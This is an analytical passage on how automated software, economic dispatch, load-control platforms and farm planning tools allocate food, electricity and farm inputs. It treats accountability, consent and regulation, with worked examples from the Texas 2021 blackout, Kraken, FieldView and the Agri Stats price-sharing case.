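People can also help write a rule instead of voting on a finished one. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Dispatchers had been choosing each recipient by hand, each handling more than 100 donations on a busy day, and 20 percent of the organisations were receiving 70 percent of the donations.

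Lee and colleagues recruited 23 participants: three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. The rule took shape in four steps:

1. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and chose which should get a donation. The pairs differed in travel time, local poverty, the date of the last donation and other factors.
2. A program estimated from these choices how much weight the participant gave to each factor. Most participants also wrote a scoring rule of their own.
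3. Those who finished the study chose whichever model represented them better. Ten chose the program's estimate and five their own rule.
4. For each new donation, every model ranks the eligible recipients. With 100 recipients, its first choice gets 99 points and its last gets none. The program adds up the points and shows a dispatcher the top twelve.

The way Lee and colleagues asked people for their preferences affected the answers. One staff member favoured poor neighbourhoods when she wrote rules, but gave more weight to travel time when she compared pairs, because the comparisons reminded her of daily operations. She chose the model based on the pairs. A man from a recipient organisation kept the rule he had written, although it predicted only 76 percent of his answers and the program's model predicted 90 percent. He thought policy should follow principles instead of case-by-case reactions.

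Participants in the study by Lee and colleagues wanted unequal votes. On average, they gave 46 percent of the voting power to the charity's staff, 24 percent to recipient organisations, 19 percent to volunteers and 11 percent to donors. There were only three staff members, so each had about 15 votes out of 100, compared with 3 for each person from a recipient organisation.

Lee and colleagues tested the finished rule on 1,760 donations from 2018:

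| Measure | Dispatchers | Participants' rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations per organisation (0 = equal, 100 = one gets all) | 68 | 42 |
| Share going to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The rule therefore improved equity without lengthening the typical trip, but only in a replay of old records, which cannot show whether volunteers would have accepted the new trips. The replay also compared the rule with the dispatchers, although the plan was for dispatchers to choose from the rule's suggestions. And because Lee and colleagues did not test a rule written by staff alone, some of the improvement may have come simply from using a consistent rule. Choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32.

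The effect on opinion was mostly positive. All the participants said that including several groups made the rule seem fairer, and almost all liked that a person would make the final decision. One staff member pointed out that a dispatcher might know which organisation makes peach pies. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing that staff gave less weight to poverty and food access than she did, though she still thought the rule was fair. Openness can reveal a disagreement people would otherwise have missed, which is a good reason for it even when it makes an organisation less popular.

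The people who eat the food, and who would go hungry if the rule failed, took no part. Lee and colleagues explain that staff of the recipient organisations spoke for these clients because the clients knew little about how the deliveries worked and the charity, for privacy reasons, did not have their contact details. The researchers planned to include clients later, but until then the approval came only from people who give, carry or hand out the food.

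### Judges, car chargers and heat pumps

Opinion surveys suggest that many people distrust automated decisions about individuals. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, cites a 2018 Pew survey in which 42 percent of Americans found automated risk scores acceptable for parole decisions and 56 percent did not. In a 2024 American study by Kim and Peng, people generally preferred human to AI judges, but members of racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority did. They may have been comparing AI judges with the courts they knew. These results are only a rough guide to what people would accept from a water agency, because a water plan has to settle competing claims among many users, not decide one person's case.

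Surveys about load control, in which a company remotely adjusts customers' electrical devices, are closer to the subject. In *What Will You Accept?*, Liepold and Madlener (2025) surveyed 10,346 people in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. In a conjoint experiment, respondents chose between packages that differed in several features, which lets researchers estimate how much each feature matters.

Payment mattered most, followed by how long and how often the company would intervene. People strongly preferred to keep some control and would accept less money to keep it. If a household wants €50 a year to let a company manage its heat pump, but only €40 if it can override the company, the override is worth €10 a year to the household. A utility that removes the override to gain a little flexibility may have to pay more for every customer it signs up. The type of device made little difference, though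 people wanted the most compensation for control of their car chargers.

Liepold and Madlener found that social and economic background had only minor effects. However, Liepold's conference abstract, *Eliciting Occupants' Preferences for Direct Load Control in Residential Buildings*, reports that these factors played a significant role. The difference matters for fairness because a payment large enough for a poor household to accept a colder evening might not be enough for a rich one.

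The reason a company gives for controlling customers' electricity use can also affect whether they accept it. In Sweden, Energiforsk's *Consumer preferences and soft load control* (2018) found that an environmental message made people more likely to join a programme that controlled their load often, but no more tolerant of "hard" load control.

All these answers are stated preferences, and respondents could say yes without having to follow through. The Smart Energy Consumer Collaborative (2025) reported that 79 percent of people in an American survey said they were likely to join a behavioural winter programme, which relies on customers to change their own habits. The figure does not show that 79 percent would let a utility turn down their heating. The votes in the coin game were observed choices that affected the players' pay, but they covered only four more rounds in a study that paid at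 most £8.

Load control is also an easier case for consent than water, because a household that dislikes the terms can refuse them and keep its supply. Utilities can observe how many customers enrol and how often they override an adjustment, but the default affects both numbers. If a company turns down every thermostat unless the household objects, it cannot tell from its records which customers agreed and which were asleep or could not find the button. To learn which customers consent, the company would have to tell them when each adjustment begins and make it easy to refuse.

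## Electricity: automatic dispatch, remote control of devices and the Texas blackout

Economic dispatch is the least-cost calculation of what each power plant should produce. Large grid operators repeat it every few minutes and send the results straight to the plants. Households cannot opt out of it, although they can refuse to let a company adjust their heat pumps. Most customers notice dispatch only when there is too little power to meet demand.

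### Two plants and one line

Suppose a grid has two regions. The north uses 30 megawatts (MW) and has a plant that can produce up to 100 MW at $20 per megawatt-hour (MWh), the energy that one megawatt delivers in an hour. The south uses 100 MW and has a large plant that costs $50 per MWh. The line between them can carry 60 MW. Writing n and s for the output of the northern and southern plants, the operator's program solves this problem:

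minimise 20n + 50s

subject to n + s = 130, n − 30 ≤ 60, and n between 0 and 100.

The northern plant is cheaper, so the program uses it as much as possible. At full output it would have 70 MW left over for the south, 10 MW more than the line can carry. The northern plant therefore runs at 90 MW and the southern one at 40 MW, for a total cost of $3,800 an hour.

The price in each region is the cost of supplying one more megawatt there. It is $20 in the north, because the northern plant has 10 MW to spare, and $50 in the south, because the line is full and only the southern plant can supply more power there. The line has a shadow price of $30, since each extra megawatt of capacity would replace $50 southern power with $20 northern power.

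An engineer might conclude that the operator should build a bigger line. The table compares the results for one hour.

| | Line carries 60 MW | Line carries 80 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Output, north and south | 90 and 40 MW | 100 and 30 MW |
| Price, north and south | $20 and $50 | $50 and $50 |
| Cost of generation | $3,800 | $3,500 |
| Customers pay | $5,600 | $6,500 |
| Northern plant earns above its costs | $0 | $3,000 |

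The bigger line saves $300 an hour, but customers in the north pay $900 more. Their plant now runs at full output, so any extra power has to come from the south at $50. With the smaller line, customers pay $1,800 more than the plants receive, and the operator usually passes this surplus on to network users or to traders who hold rights to it. Minimizing cost is a defensible objective, but it does not determine who should get the savings.

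### Who writes the rules, and what AI does

People decide that the program should minimise cost, which plants may take part and what happens in a shortage. In much of the United States, a non-profit grid operator runs the market. Committees of generators, network companies, retailers and large customers work on its detailed rules, which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can reject. The main Texas grid is largely outside federal regulation. Its operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), answers to the state's Public Utility Commission, whose members the governor appoints. Britain's operator has been publicly owned since 2024, and the regulator Ofgem oversees it.

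The dispatch program's objective and most of its rules are public. The committees are harder for outsiders to influence, because households, unlike generating companies, cannot pay staff to attend every meeting. Engineers on shift can override the program by ordering a plant to run or, in an emergency, by having customers disconnected.

Dispatch programs mostly follow equations that people wrote. In 2026, control rooms use machine learning mainly for advice and for forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine. Some operators are also trying out language models as assistants. In 2025, California's grid operator announced a trial of Genie, a generative AI program that analyses reports of out-of-service equipment, which engineers had been reading themselves. Even a forecast can affect who gets power. If a model underestimates southern demand and the southern plant needs six hours to start another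 unit, the operator may run short even though a person approved every step.

The main exceptions are outside the control room, where software charges and discharges batteries and household devices without waiting for anyone's approval.

### Texas, February 2021

In February 2021 a winter storm brought several days of extreme cold to Texas. Gas wells, pipelines and power plant equipment froze as demand for heating rose sharply. Supply and demand on a grid have to match from second to second, and the grid's frequency falls when supply is too low. Early on 15 February it stayed below 59.4 hertz, against a normal 60, for more than four minutes. Had it stayed there for nine minutes, more plants would have disconnected automatically to prevent damage, and the entire grid could have collapsed.

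ERCOT prevented this by ordering load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of customers. It told each network company how many megawatts to cut, based on the company's share of peak demand, and the companies chose which circuits to switch off. The cuts reached 20,000 MW. The companies had meant to rotate the cuts so that no neighbourhood would be without power for long, but they had to protect circuits that served hospitals and other critical sites, which left too few others to rotate. Some people had no power for up to four days. Some companies also cut off gas facilities that nobody had registered as critical, which left power plants with even less fuel.

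The Texas Tribune reports that more than 240 people died, and that some estimates put the damage at more than $300 billion. A proportional rule determined each company's share of the power cuts. Which neighbourhoods lost power depended largely on lists of critical circuits, and no optimiser was involved in that choice.

Software did affect the price. Suppose the southern plant in the example freezes. The south still needs 100 MW but can get only 60 MW from the north, so the operator disconnects 45 MW of customers, which leaves a small margin. The remaining southern customers use 55 MW, which the northern plant can supply without filling the line, so the program sets the price at $20 everywhere. Nearly half the south has no power, but the price doesn't reflect the shortage because the calculation no longer includes the disconnected customers.

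Texas adds a scarcity charge, so its price did not drop that far, but at times it fell to about $1,200 per MWh while millions of people had no electricity. The Public Utility Commission considered this inconsistent with the design of the market. On 15 and 16 February it issued two orders that raised the price to $9,000, the maximum under its rules. The commissioners reasoned that scarcity is greatest when customers have lost their supply, so the price should be highest then too.

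Their reasoning had some merit, since a high price encourages factories to use less electricity and rewards owners who prepared their power plants for winter, but a high price cannot thaw a frozen pipeline. ERCOT also kept the price at the maximum for about 32 hours after the load shedding ended. The market's independent monitor calculated that this added $16 billion in charges, though the net transfer was smaller because many companies were both buying and selling.

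At $9,000 per MWh, a home that used 50 kWh in a day would owe $450. Most households had fixed rates, but a retailer called Griddy passed wholesale prices to about 29,000 customers, some of whom received bills for thousands of dollars. Brazos Electric, a large cooperative that supplied power to rural Texas, filed for bankruptcy after receiving its bill from ERCOT.

### Officials chose the price, and the courts closed the case

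People who wanted compensation could try to sue the grid operator, challenge the price, or sue the companies whose plants had failed, but the Texas Supreme Court blocked each of these options in turn.

In 2023 the Texas Supreme Court ruled five to four that ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, has sovereign immunity, which largely protects government agencies from civil lawsuits. ERCOT is legally a private non-profit corporation, but the majority held that it "provides an essential governmental service", the Texas Tribune reports.

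In 2024 the Texas Supreme Court upheld the two pricing orders, ruling that the commission had acted within its powers. A lower court had struck the orders down because Texas law prefers competition to regulation and the commission had in effect fixed a price.

Tens of thousands of residents and small businesses sued the generators, but an appeals court found that their claims had "no basis in law or fact". Texas separates the companies that generate power from those that deliver it and those that sell it to households, and the court held that a wholesale generator has no legal duty to keep retail customers supplied. The suits ended in March 2026, when the Supreme Court let that result stand. According to the Tribune, it gave no reasons, and four of its nine justices took no part. In 2025 the Supreme Court had also considered claims against the companies that own the wires. It rejected a nuisance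 claim but allowed the plaintiffs to redraft one of gross negligence.

Legal obstacles, rather than automation, prevented people from getting compensation. These were immunity, the commission's broad powers and the lack of a duty between generators and households. Officials chose the $9,000 price in a written order, so it was clear who had made the decision, and there was no responsibility gap of the kind philosophers describe.

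If the commission had written the same rule into ERCOT's software a year earlier, the price would have reached $9,000 without a new order. ERCOT's immunity would have been the same, but lawyers would have had to challenge an old technical rule, and most customers would not have heard of it until their bills arrived. When officials override a program in writing, they at least create something a court can review.

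After the blackout, legislators questioned the people in charge at public hearings, all three utility commissioners resigned within about a month, and ERCOT's board dismissed its chief executive. The state then required power companies to prepare for extreme weather, replaced the industry representatives on ERCOT's board with members with no ties to the industry, and lowered the maximum price to $5,000. This was accountability in Bovens's sense, but it did not compensate anyone. Sandie Haverlah, president of the Texas Consumer Association, told the Tribune that the weather measures had also raised customers' bills.

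### Kraken, a platform that rival suppliers share

The Texas network companies cut off whole circuits because they could not easily select individual appliances. An orchestration platform can select them, so it can handle a shortage much more gently, for example by delaying a car's charging for two hours while leaving the lights on. The best-known platform is Kraken, which the British supplier Octopus Energy built for its own use and then licensed to its competitors.

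Kraken's most widely quoted figure is its number of customer accounts, which reached 95 million under contract at the end of June 2026, according to the *Origin FY26 investor presentation* (2026) from Origin Energy, an Australian energy company that uses Kraken and owns part of it. These accounts include water and broadband customers, and some are not yet on the system. Kraken Technologies' *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* for the nine months to January 2025 gave 62.7 million accounts under contract, of which 41.3 million were live.

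Kraken's software can use a customer's account to send bills and help staff answer questions, but the account does not allow it to switch anything on or off. In January 2025 Kraken managed 372,000 household devices, fewer than one for every hundred live accounts. The table lists accounts and managed devices separately.

| What Kraken counts | Number | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts under contract, June 2026 | 95 million | Billing and customer service, once live |
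| Accounts live, January 2025 | 41.3 million | Billing and customer service |
| Household devices, January 2025 | 372,000 | Decides when to charge or heat |
| UK battery sites, January 2025 | About half | Controls and optimises charging and discharging |

In a more recent but undated statement, Kraken reports over 500,000 devices and 2 gigawatts (GW) of power. That is an average of 4 kilowatts per device, roughly what a car charger or heat pump draws when running. The 2 GW therefore looks like the devices' combined capacity, which is more than Kraken could shift at any one moment because most cars are not charging. The annual report's figure of 2.7 GW includes large batteries and other grid equipment, so the difference between the two figures does not measure Kraken's growth.

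Kraken has more direct power over batteries than over billing. Transport and Energy, a trade publication, also reports that Kraken runs about half of the UK's grid-scale batteries, through partnerships with utilities, suppliers and traders. These partners may set the trading strategy that the software follows, so Kraken's role could range from carrying out their orders to deciding when each battery discharges.

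### Market shares and shared software

Kraken's reach in Britain is hard to see in market statistics that list each supplier separately. *E.ON Next completes Ovo Energy takeover to create 'big three'* (Young, 2026) gives Octopus 26 percent of household accounts, E.ON Next 25 percent and British Gas 23 percent. Five suppliers hold about 90 percent of accounts, and three of them, Octopus, E.ON Next and EDF, use Kraken.

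E.ON Next gained four million of its households by buying Ovo, whose customers are on Kaluza, a rival to Kraken. If E.ON Next's accounts divide in the same proportion as its households, about 7.8 million of them did not come from Ovo. Adding Octopus's 14.3 million accounts and the 5.8 million that EDF had moved to Kraken by January 2025 gives roughly 28 million accounts on Kraken, or about half the British market.

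The Competition and Markets Authority's *E.ON / OVO merger inquiry* (2026) cleared the takeover on 1 October. The merger of two suppliers is a separate question from how many suppliers depend on the same software company. A fault or security breach in their shared billing software, or a rise in its licence fees, could affect E.ON Next, OVO and Octopus at once. Sharing the software does not mean that they set prices together, and E.ON Next can still undercut Octopus.

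Until recently, these suppliers were also paying a company owned by their largest competitor. The board of Octopus's parent company governed Kraken, which had no board of its own. Origin Energy (2026) reported that Octopus and Kraken have now legally separated and that Kraken completed a US$1 billion share sale in July 2026. Kraken's chief executive, Amir Orad, described the future company as a "neutral, global operating system for utilities" in The Nightly's *Origin Energy-backed software platform Kraken now valued at nearly $13b*.

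The separation makes that description more credible, but clients still own part of the company:

- Octopus was to keep 13.7 percent of Kraken as its "foundation customer", according to Origin Energy (2025).
- Octopus's existing shareholders received shares in Kraken directly, so many of the same investors own both companies.
- Origin gave up its exclusive right to use Kraken in Australia in return for an extra 1.5 percent, according to the Australian competition regulator, the ACCC.
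- A large energy retailer that brought over 10 million accounts also agreed to buy shares, RTTNews reported, without naming it.

A small supplier that uses Kraken might reasonably ask whether these shareholders' requests get priority. But giving up exclusivity helps Origin's competitors in Australia, which can now buy the same software.

### Savings and dependence

Flexible charging saves customers money, although most of the figures come from companies that sell it. BusinessGreen's *Smart tariffs have saved Octopus Energy customers almost £1bn since 2017* (2026) reports Octopus's own total for more than a million customers. That is less than £1,000 each over up to nine years, and the total depends on which tariff those customers would otherwise have chosen. Kraken says it saves consumers more than $200 million a year, or about $400 per device. This is plausible, because the British government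 estimates that a driver who charges at home can save £330 a year through smart charging.

Customers without flexible devices may also benefit, because the country needs fewer power plants and cables when demand moves away from the early evening. But the largest savings go to people who can afford an electric car or a heat pump and have somewhere to put it. The consumer group Which? examined this question in September 2026. Its paper, by Edgar, in *Household Energy Flexibility*, includes a contribution from Michael Fell of University College London on "flexibility capital", the resources that allow a household to change when it uses power. A nurse who works nights and rents a flat with electric heaters, for example, has little flexibility capital.

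Suppliers that depend on Kraken have some alternatives. E.ON agreed to keep the licence for Kaluza for Ovo's customers, according to Enlit World's *E.ON to buy OVO in deal set to reshape UK energy market*. E.ON therefore uses two competing platforms, which should help it negotiate with both. E.ON will lose that advantage if it later moves all its customers to one system to save money. Kraken also co-founded the Mercury Consortium, which is developing a common standard for connecting household devices. The standard would make it easier for customers to leave Kraken, but also easier for Kraken to connect more devices.

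Moving all of a supplier's accounts to another platform is slow. EDF took up to nine months to transfer its last 1.2 million accounts to Kraken, and at that rate all 5.8 million would take more than three and a half years. The right to leave a contract after a year is of little use to a supplier if the move takes three years. The supplier also loses bargaining power as its staff forget the old system, just as a farmer does when she stops drawing up her own pumping schedule.

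A platform on this scale can also endanger the grid. If 500,000 devices, each drawing 4 kW, were all in one country and a faulty command switched them on together, demand would jump by 2 GW. Britain's operator normally plans to withstand the sudden loss of about 1.8 GW of generation. Kraken's devices are in several countries and some would already be running, so the risk in Britain is smaller, but it will grow if the government achieves its aim of 10 to 12 GW of flexible demand by 2030.

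### Britain's load control licence

Britain plans to license companies that control household devices. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2026) sets out the decisions the government published in August. The government intended to put the regulations before Parliament in autumn 2026 and open licence applications in March 2027. From March 2028, operating without a licence or an exemption would be an offence. None of this is final, because the consultation draft, the UK Government's *The Electricity Act 1989 (Load Control Licence) Regulations 2026* (2026), requires the approval of both Houses.

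The licence covers two roles, and one company can do both. A flexibility service provider has the contract with the customer. A load controller creates the signal that adjusts a device, or changes a signal to alter its effect. If EDF offers a charging service and Kraken's software sends the commands, then EDF appears to be the provider and Kraken the load controller. The customer would at least know to take a complaint to EDF first.

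Whether a company needs a licence depends on the kind of message it sends. An instruction, such as stopping a charger until midnight, counts as load control, and so does a constraint, such as limiting the charger to 5 kilowatts between 5 pm and 7 pm. An incentive, such as a list of tomorrow's prices, does not, because the device works out its own schedule.

The device's manufacturer, which wrote the software that calculates this schedule, may not need a licence either. The government plans to exempt load control that serves only the customer and provides no services to the grid or to electricity traders. A manufacturer that runs heat pumps from its own servers to reduce their owners' bills would therefore not need a licence, even if it controlled a hundred thousand of them. The exemption would spare small firms and makers of ordinary smart devices a lot of paperwork, but a faulty update from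 an exempt manufacturer could disturb the grid as much as one from a licensed company.

Providers must treat customers fairly, give them clear information and take extra care with vulnerable people. They may recommend only suitable services and must explain the main terms, including charges, the length of the contract and the nature of any reward, though they need not promise an amount. Some respondents to the consultation wanted these terms to include the customer's right to override the company, but the government refused. Separate rules will require manufacturers to build an override into new devices. Ofgem also advises providers to offer one, but its guidance is not binding, so customers with older devices may have weaker protection.

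**Exit.** Customers must be able to leave on fair and reasonable terms, and an exit fee may not exceed the provider's direct economic loss. The same limit applies if the provider supplied a battery on credit, but the fee could then still be large. The condition does not guarantee that another company can operate the device. Load controllers have no equivalent duty to help customers switch, although some respondents warned that they could become "technical gatekeepers". The government expects providers to deal with this in their contracts with load controllers. That may work for EDF, but a small provider has less power to demand such a clause from a company of Kraken's size.

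Load controllers must meet cyber security standards, check their data for irregularities and take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm to customers, devices and the grid. Firms that control less than 300 MW, about 75,000 devices at 4 kilowatts each, face lighter cyber requirements, and newly licensed firms in this group will have 18 months from March 2028 to comply. As a last resort, Ofgem can revoke the licence of a firm that breaches the network security rules.

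Ofgem's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems* (2026) provides that a company receives its licence automatically if the regulator has not processed its application within nine months. This prevents delays at the regulator from shutting down a working service, but an overloaded regulator could license a company it had never properly examined. Ofgem also intends to exempt licensed electricity suppliers from several conditions, including those on fairness and exit, where their existing licences provide enough protection.

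### Whether the licence reaches the objective

None of these conditions specifies what a load controller's software should maximise. Kraken's annual report says that its household service charges cars and heats homes at "the cleanest, most affordable times", to maximise savings and minimise emissions. The cheapest hours are often also the cleanest, because wind and solar power are plentiful then, but when the two differ, somebody has to decide which aim comes first.

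Suppose a driver plugs in her car at 6 pm and needs 20 kilowatt-hours by morning. She pays her supplier 8p per kilowatt-hour whenever the car charges, so her bill is £1.60. At 1 am the power costs the supplier 4p per kilowatt-hour and causes 150 grams of carbon dioxide emissions. At 4 am it costs 5p and causes 50 grams. Charging at 1 am instead of 4 am earns the supplier an extra 20p but causes 2 kilograms more emissions. The driver will have a full battery in the morning whichever hour the software chooses, and she probably won't know there was a choice.

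Under the proposed conditions, the supplier could choose the 20p every night. It would have to tell her about charges and rewards, but the list of main terms does not include the objective. The rule on fair treatment might apply if the software left a vulnerable person in a cold house, and the duty to check for foreseeable harm would limit commands that endangered the grid. Within these limits the company can decide what to pursue, whereas the least-cost objective of economic dispatch is public and regulated.

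This may be acceptable for a car charger, because the stakes are small and the driver can switch providers if she finds a better offer and her charger is compatible. It would be harder to defend if flexible devices reached 12 GW and the same software decided whose heating to reduce during a cold week. Ofgem could then require companies to state their objective and the order in which they would reduce supply, much as ERCOT's rules set each network company's share of the cuts. Texas had such a rule before the storm, but nobody had tested whether the companies could rotate 20,000 MW of cuts.

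## Food and water: farm platforms, shared industry data and automated irrigation

A farmer who asks a platform for a planting plan supplies part of the software's objective by entering what she pays for seed and what she expects to earn from her grain, whereas a driver who lets a company schedule her car's charging may never learn what that software is designed to achieve. But the company that wrote the rest of the farmer's calculation may also sell her the seed.

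### From field records to a planting plan

Climate FieldView belongs to Bayer, a German company that sells seeds and pesticides. Rosado and Vogliano, in *Commons to Code*, a case study for the campaign organisation ETC Group, report that FieldView covers 220 million acres in more than 20 countries. Climate FieldView's *FieldView™ Seed Scripts* explains how a farmer gets an advanced planting plan, or "prescription", which is available only for corn:

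1. She picks a field. It needs two years of yield records or three years of satellite images, and corn must have grown there in one of those years.
2. She can leave out any year that she considers unrepresentative.
3. She enters the planting date, the hybrid (the variety of seed), her target yield, the cost of her seed and the price she expects for the grain.
4. The software divides the field into zones and proposes how densely to plant each one.
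5. She can change the figures, compare the results and edit the plan by hand.
6. When she saves the plan, it goes to an app in the tractor cab.

She can refuse the plan at any point until the planter starts. Farmers used to carry plans to their machines on thumb drives, but Bayer (2026) announced that American customers could now send them wirelessly to John Deere's equipment software. This saves time and prevents mistakes, though it also makes it a little easier to run a plan that nobody has looked at closely.

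The fourth step is the hardest for a farmer to check. Suppose 30,000 seeds an acre would yield 200 bushels and 34,000 would yield 205. Seed costs $4 per thousand, so the denser planting costs $16 more an acre. If corn sells for $4 a bushel, the extra five bushels bring in $20, so she should plant more. At $3 a bushel they bring in $15, which doesn't cover the extra seed.

If the model overestimates the gain by one bushel an acre, then at $3 a bushel it values the extra corn at $18 an acre and recommends the denser planting. On 1,000 acres, the farmer loses $1,000 and the seed seller takes in another $16,000. She is unlikely to notice an error of one bushel in 200, since the weather changes yields by much more. Nobody has shown that Bayer biases its estimates, and FieldView writes plans for nearly any brand of seed. But Bayer has an incentive to overestimate the gain, and being able to edit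 the plan doesn't help a farmer who has no better estimate.

### Spraying and credit

FieldView's spraying plans leave more decisions to the farmer. According to *Manual Scripting for Crop Protection with FieldView*, she selects the product and rate for each zone before she exports the plan. Some newer sprayers detect weeds or pests and spray them automatically. The farmer decides whether to switch such a machine on but cannot approve each of the thousands of decisions it then makes.

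Farm records can also affect whether a farmer gets a loan. Friends of the Earth Europe (2025) notes that FieldView is aimed at financial institutions and retailers as well as farmers. Rosado and Vogliano describe two Indian platforms, DeHaat and AgroStar, that combine farming advice with finance and use farm data to decide who can borrow. They worked from company documents, policy papers and academic literature, so they explain how such a system works but not how many farmers it has turned down.

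| Recommendation | What the farmer can decide | What is hard for her to refuse or check |
|---|---|---|
| Planting plan | Which records to use, which hybrid, the final density | The yield estimates behind the proposed density |
| Spraying plan | Product, zones and rate | The images and records used to draw the zones |
| Automatic sprayer | Whether to use it, and with which product | Each decision to spray |
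| Loan | Whether to share her records | The lender's assessment, or the loss of the loan if she shares nothing |

A farmer has the least control over the loan decision. She can quickly change a planting plan she thinks is wrong, but a lender has no reason to let her edit her own credit score.

### Whether platforms steer what farmers grow

The International Panel of Experts on Sustainable Food Systems (IPES-Food), a think tank, published the best-known recent critique of these platforms in February 2026. It argues that an alliance of technology and farming companies is gaining control over how people produce food. According to Knowledge4Policy's *Head In The Cloud* (2026), a European Commission summary, IPES-Food compared a commercially popular innovation with a farmer-led one for each of three problems that farmers face: keeping soil healthy, controlling pests and coping with a changing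 climate. For example, it compared gene-edited seeds with seeds that farmers breed and exchange. It judged the innovations on ecology, fairness, autonomy, knowledge and power.

The alliances are easy to document because the companies announce them. IPES-Food names Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba as suppliers of cloud services and AI tools to agriculture. Rosado and Vogliano list similar partnerships between Microsoft and both Bayer and the seed company Corteva, and one in which the chemical company BASF uses Google's AI in its crop adviser. These agreements show who supplies the software, but not whether farmers follow its recommendations.

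Third World Network's *Challenging the false promise of digital agriculture* (2026) reproduces a press release in which IPES-Food makes the stronger claim that technology firms use AI to steer decisions about crops and inputs. Neither the release nor the summary published with it gives a measured change in what farmers planted. The method is also poorly suited to finding one, because it compares kinds of innovation. A test of steering would compare the crops on farms that joined a platform with those on similar farms that did not, before and after the first group joined.

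FieldView's planting tool gives the claim only limited support. The farmer names the crop and hybrid before the software calculates anything, so the tool does not choose them. It could still influence her next choice, because it offers an advanced plan for corn but not for oats. The effect would be subtle, and researchers would need several seasons of records to separate it from the effect of changing crop prices.

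Supporters of the critique sometimes overstate the platform's reach. Clément, Colombant and Lim (2026), in *The Hunger for Data in Agriculture*, write that FieldView processes data from hundreds of millions of hectares a year. Rosado and Vogliano report 220 million acres, or about 89 million hectares, which is still two and a half times the area of Germany.

In response to the report, a Bayer spokesperson told SciDev.Net that digital tools widen farmers' opportunities and that farmers are free to choose which technologies they use (*Big tech 'leave poor farmers sidelined' in AI revolution*, 2026). The other companies that SciDev.Net contacted did not respond. The planting tool supports Bayer's point that farmers have a formal choice. But Lim Li Ching, the report's lead author, argues that a farmer who has joined a closed system finds it hard to leave without losing her data and the tools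 she uses to make decisions.

Farmers may soon get planting advice from companies that do not sell seed. Clément and colleagues report that in May 2026 the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership with the AI company Anthropic, whose model Claude will give personalised planting advice to farmers in low- and middle-income countries. This removes the seed seller's conflict of interest, but a farmer with a small plot and no soil tests will be no better able to tell when the advice is wrong.

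### Adoption, yields and the cost of leaving

Most American farms do not yet use these systems. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2024 that 27 percent of farms and ranches used precision agriculture, a broad term that includes satellite-guided steering as well as planting plans. The share of farmland is higher because large farms are more likely to use it. Public money may raise both figures. Inside Climate News' *The Farming Industry Has Embraced 'Precision Agriculture' and AI* describes a draft US farm bill from early 2026 that would let the government pay up to 90 percent of a farmer's costs for such equipment when it counts as conservation.

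The measured benefits are modest. David Schimmelpfennig, a US Department of Agriculture economist, estimated in 2016 that GPS mapping of soil and yields raised a corn farm's operating profit by almost 3 percent, and that machines that vary seed or fertiliser across a field raised it by about 1 percent. His survey data came from 2010, before the current AI tools, and better-managed farms may both adopt more technology and earn more. In field trials across Indiana, Robert Nielsen and fellow agronomists at Purdue University found that the best seed density for corn differed little between average and high-yielding fields. If that holds elsewhere, farmers gain little from setting a separate seeding rate for each zone, however good the software.

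The evidence for environmental benefits is even weaker. Inside Climate News reports that a peer-reviewed study published in January 2026 found some evidence of lower fertiliser use, but concluded that claims about sustainability were "not fully tested nor supported by evidence". The American Farm Bureau Federation, the largest US farm lobby, has called its approach to AI "cautious".

Claims about what farmers lose by switching platforms rest mostly on argument. A FieldView user can export a finished plan in several file formats, and since September 2025 the EU's Data Act has given users of connected machines, including tractors, a right to the data those machines generate. But users can't take FieldView's model with them, which according to FieldView draws on more than a million test plots. A farmer who moved ten years of yield maps to a competitor might still get worse advice for a season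 or two. Nobody appears to have measured how much worse, although a trial that gave the same records to two platforms would be cheap to run.

### Agri Stats and the meat processors

Unlike a single corn farmer who learns her neighbour's yield, the largest American meat processors can move the price of what they sell. For decades, many of them shared their figures through Agri Stats, an Indiana company that took data on prices, output and costs directly from their accounting systems, audited it, and sent back reports comparing each firm with its rivals.

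The US government sued Agri Stats in September 2023, and six states joined the case. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) explains how the company's reports allegedly raised prices. A weekly sales report showed a processor how its price for a product, such as a pack of boneless chicken breast, compared with the national average, where it ranked (fifth out of six, for example) and how much more it would earn at the average price. A processor with one of the lowest prices knew it could charge more, because a supermarket that objected would find few cheaper suppliers. Agri Stats refused to sell the reports to supermarkets, so they could not see the same figures.

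The alleged effect on output depends on how fast rivals notice a change. Suppose two processors each earn $10 million a week while both hold production down. If one expands, it earns $15 million a week until the other finds out. Then both expand, prices fall, and each earns $8 million. Over 26 weeks, the gain from expanding when the rival takes L weeks to notice is

5L − 2(26 − L) = 7L − 52 (in millions of dollars)

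If the rival notices after two weeks, the firm that expanded loses $38 million, so it will probably not try. If the rival takes 13 weeks to notice, the firm gains $39 million and shoppers get more chicken. The firm breaks even if the rival notices after about seven and a half weeks. Agri Stats' weekly reports contained figures that were 6 to 13 days old. Neither firm in this example has to promise the other anything, just as the AI pricing agents kept prices high without an agreement.

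The government's economic expert, Marc Rysman, found that processors were nearly twice as likely to raise a product's price when Agri Stats showed it was low as to cut it when Agri Stats showed it was high. Agri Stats stopped its pork and turkey reports in response to private lawsuits, and Rysman estimated that prices then fell by up to 14.7 percent for pork and 13.6 percent for turkey. Bacon prices rose by over 20 percent after Agri Stats began reporting on bacon and fell by about 8.6 percent after it stopped.

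These estimates support the government's account, but no trial tested them. The lawsuits that ended the pork and turkey reports may also have made processors more careful about raising prices, which would make the reports' effect look larger than it was. For bacon, a rise of 20 percent followed by a fall of 8.6 percent leaves the price almost 10 percent above where it started, so either part of the effect persisted or something else was pushing prices up.

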